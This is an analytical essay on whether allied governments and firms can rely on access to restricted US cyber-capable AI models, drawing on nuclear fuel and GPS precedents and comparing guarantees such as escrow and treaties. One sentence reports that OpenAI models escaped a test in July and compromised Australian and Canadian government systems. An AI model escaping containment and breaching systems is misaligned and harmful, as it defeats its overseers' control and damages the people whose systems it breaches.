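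On 6 October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into "Specialized Access", the highest of three tiers in its verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They keep the models they already use without a new review, but Anthropic and the US government together examine every new applicant for that tier. The lowest tier, for defensive work, also includes Mythos 5.1 and is easier to enter, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven working days. Its criteria include "the risk that access could be compelled", which mirrors the foreigners' own complaint. A bank may therefore find it harder to qualify if its own government could force it to hand over the use of its account.

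OpenAI was the first to help the EU. On 7 May it began offering vetted European defenders a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026). It was a good substitute for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's hardest set of cyber tasks, and Mythos Preview solved 68.6 per cent.

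Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still asking for Mythos on 1 July, so ENISA had evidently not yet received the model through its membership of Glasswing. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) says ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners. TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* says it had waited only about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 in September, and by December OpenAI was two generations past GPT-5.5. An offer of a named model loses much of its value within months unless it also covers the model's successors.

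The EU has some legal leverage of its own. Since 2 August, the AI Act, its main law on AI, has let the Commission request access to models it thinks pose a systemic risk, according to TecnoAndroid. But this access is for testing, so ENISA can use it to find out how dangerous a model is, while a Portuguese power company that wants to repair its software with the model still needs its own account.

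Britain's experience is the least reassuring, because few countries have a stronger claim to trust. Its AI Security Institute had long tested American models before release. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop this, arguing that the companies are American and the United States should test their models first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, so a request was enough to interrupt the arrangement without a licence or order. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the administration reversed its decision about two weeks later. Kommersant attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

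In Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, the Democratic congresswoman says the United States was wrong to withhold Mythos from its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and Australia, and that these partners should get priority access. If her party acts on this, closer allies may get a law they can cite. For now, Washington decides which allies can use the most cyber-capable models, as Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.

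### Fuel for Tarapur

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, India. In return, India agreed to use only American fuel there and to accept inspections.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period, the act barred fuel exports to countries without nuclear weapons status that would not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India refused and accused Washington of breaking the 1963 agreement. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected two shipments, and President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block him, but the Senate allowed the shipments by 48 votes to 46. Two years later the two governments settled the dispute by having France supply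 fuel for the reactors.

India had a formal agreement between governments with a fixed term, which seemed like the firmest kind of promise. A later US Congress, reacting to a nuclear test not anticipated in the agreement, passed a law that overrode it, and a president who wanted to keep supplying India could only delay the cutoff. India managed because it had time to find another supplier and French uranium worked as well as American.

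A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel in its core, but an API customer loses access as soon as the supplier closes the account. There is also no French equivalent of Mythos. The nearest replacement is an open-weight model some months behind, which is good enough for a tax office but may not be for a bank under cyberattack.

When the United States and India signed a new nuclear agreement in 2008, the United States promised to help India build a fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to convene other suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain. President Bush told Congress that these assurances were political and not legally binding. A reserve is more reliable than these assurances, because fuel already in India doesn't depend on what a later president decides.

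The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has since created a uranium reserve for any qualifying country. Its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019, holds 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. A government can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, it can't get fuel elsewhere and it meets the inspection rules. The agency's head decides whether these conditions are met, so a supplier that has fallen out with the customer can't veto the sale.

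A bank of model weights would work less well than a bank of uranium fuel, because uranium stays usable in storage while a stored model is out of date within a year or so. A fuel bank can also hand over one load without losing control of the rest, whereas a government that receives weights can copy them without limit. A closer equivalent would be an international body that ran a copy of the model on its own chips and sold API access under published rules. Its users would still hold no weights, and the body, rather than Washington, would decide whether to cut somebody off. But the United States would have to send the body the weights and trust its security.

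### GPS and Galileo

The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS and let civilians use a free signal, which it deliberately made less accurate. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres until May 2000, when President Clinton ended the degradation. European governments nevertheless decided in 2002 to build their own system, Galileo, against the Pentagon's objections. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites wouldn't be able to degrade the civilian signal in that way.

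Removing a capability is a stronger commitment than promising not to use it, but this one came too late to change Europe's plans. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, 14 years after the decision to build it, and has cost more than €10 billion. It has supplemented GPS more than replaced it. Phones use both systems together, and when Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, receivers fell back on GPS.

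The first difference between GPS and AI access is how selectively each can be cut off. GPS satellites broadcast their signal and have no way to detect who receives it. To deny the signal to one country, the US military would have to jam or degrade it across a region, which would also affect American airlines and allied soldiers there. An AI developer can close one Portuguese account without affecting anyone else.

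In June, though, the Fable 5 shutdown did work rather like GPS, because it hit Americans as well as foreigners, and the Americans had good reason to complain. Identity checks would make a future cut-off easier for Washington to impose, because it could cut off foreign customers without affecting American ones. So although the checks would make API sales safer for the supplier, they would weaken one of the foreign customer's few protections.

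Catching up was also easier in navigation than it would be in AI. Once phones could use Galileo to find their position to within a metre or so, Europe had what it needed, and it can keep that by replacing old satellites. A European AI developer would have to catch up with leaders who release better models every few months.

### Who could break each guarantee

The table compares the main ways of promising access. None of them binds everyone who could interrupt it.

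| Guarantee | Who could break it | What it would cost them | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a notice period | The developer, or the US government by order | Damages for the developer; almost nothing for the government | Price rises and commercial withdrawals |
| Treaty | The president or Congress | Reputation, and whatever retaliation the treaty allows | Slow political disputes |
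| Weights in escrow | The US government, by forbidding new deposits | A public quarrel; copies already deposited stay abroad | A long cut-off |
| Several suppliers | A government with authority over all of them | Sales lost by every one of its developers | Trouble at one company |
| Computing power on allied soil | The American operator under US orders, or the host by seizure | The site, its chips and future investment | Deterring a complete break |
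| Chipmaking tools | The country that makes the tools, or the one that supplies their parts | Heavy losses on both sides | Deterring a cut-off of many months |

A company's contract with its customers does not bind the government. If Anthropic had promised every customer 90 days' notice, it would still have had roughly 90 minutes to obey Lutnick. Notice from the government itself would help customers much more, because even a few days would let them set up a substitute before they lost access. Officials can object that warning everyone also warns the attacker, but they could give notice only to customers that a developer has already vetted and have other accounts closed at once.

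Treaties offer limited assurance because American courts apply a later act of Congress over a conflicting earlier treaty, and most trade agreements let a government set them aside for national security. But a treaty could usefully require Washington to consult an ally before cutting off its access, give the ally's officials the reasons in confidence, and accept a joint review afterwards. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Macron also wanted the security agencies to cooperate first, according to KSAT. These steps would be a small burden on the United States and would help an ally tell a real safety alarm from a bargaining tactic.

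Escrow means leaving something valuable with a third party, which hands it over if a stated event occurs. Software companies already do this with source code, so that customers can maintain a program if its maker goes bankrupt. For an AI model, the third party would hold the encrypted weights, and the parties to the agreement could split the key into five shares, any three of which would decrypt them. If the US government held two shares, the customer's government held one, and two neutral states held one each, the customer would need both neutral states to decrypt the weights without American consent.

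That arrangement deals with disagreement over the reasons for a cut-off, since neutral governments would judge them. It does little to prevent theft, because the escrow agent would become a target for intelligence services around the world. Running the weights would also require a steady supply of chips. The deposit would be useful only for some months, until a freely downloadable model performed as well. Few models would be both better than the free ones and harmless enough that Washington could tolerate a leak.

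Using several suppliers is cheaper, but how much it helps depends on where they are. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a US order that stops all American developers from serving a country, and a separate 5 per cent chance for each developer of an order against it alone. A customer with one American supplier then has a 9.8 per cent chance of losing service each year. A second American supplier reduces the chance of losing all service to 5.2 per cent, and a third reduces it only to 5.0. Adding a supplier outside American control, with the same 9.8 per cent risk, to the first two would reduce it to about 0.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whenever one government can stop all the suppliers, adding more of them cannot reduce the risk below the chance that it does so. A model the customer has already downloaded is more reliable still, as long as the customer has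 the chips to run it.

An allied country that hosts American data centres can threaten to withhold them. Head Topics reports that Anthropic is considering a handful of countries, including Australia, as a second location for training its models. A training centre would give Australia more influence than a site that only answers users' questions, because Anthropic's next model could depend on it. A dispute would then do more harm to the American side, but Australia could still lose service. American managers would obey an order from Washington to cut it off, just as they would in Abu Dhabi, and the Australian government could respond only by damaging a valuable investment in its own country.

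The Netherlands has broader leverage through ASML's lithography machines, which need regular servicing and spare parts. If the Dutch government stopped both, production of Nvidia's chips would suffer over the following months, in Taiwan and at new American factories. But ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by withholding them. European companies would also run short of chips.

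Retaliation that disrupts chip factories would also take effect too slowly for a short dispute. A developer can cut off an API in minutes, but installed chips keep working for years whatever happens to the factories. The threat might deter an American government from cutting Europe off for a year, but nobody would carry it out over an eighteen-day cutoff. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows retaliation against trade measures that a foreign country uses to force a change in European policy. The June order made no demand of Europe, so the instrument probably wouldn't have covered it.

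Supply chains may be more useful for bargaining than for making threats. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, in late June, while they were still asking for Mythos. In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration setting up five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Partners could ask for rules on model access in return for what they contribute. Meanwhile, A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios, governments have decided to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can and build around it where they can't.

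Washington would give up little by making a firm promise never to block allied customers' API access to a model more than a year old, unless the developer had to withdraw that model from everyone. By then an open-weight model is probably as good, so cutting off access would deny an adversary very little. Developers would have to keep old models running, which takes some chips, but tax offices and most businesses could plan around such a promise. It would not help with cyber defence, where the newest model matters most.

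### Models withheld from everyone

Even a guarantee of equal treatment would give foreigners only the access Americans have, and some models are not available to the American public. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said it had no plans for a general release. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the company had called the model too dangerous for the public. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities, but that no company it knew of had safeguards strong enough for general release. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.2 per cent of that number.

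Foreign governments may want developers to hold some models back. The OpenAI models that escaped a test in July also compromised Australian and Canadian government computer systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Earlier testing by Canada's own experts might have helped Canada, but a guarantee that made OpenAI release a model sooner would not have. This is why the interruption of Britain's testing matters, even though the British public lost no service.

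Foreigners can still benefit from a model they aren't allowed to use. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to find flaws in widely used software, such as a 27-year-old fault in the OpenBSD operating system, and repairing such a flaw protects everyone who installs the update. Programs that only one country uses, such as its tax system, don't get this protection, because no partner has a reason to examine them.

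Anthropic now accepts applications from security companies that want to offer this work as a service. Their staff would run the model on a customer's code and deliver a report or a repaired program, without giving the customer access to the model. A Portuguese tax office, for example, could hire such a company to check its software. If Anthropic or the US government later withdrew the company's access, the office would keep the repairs already made, but the company could no longer use the model to inspect its software.
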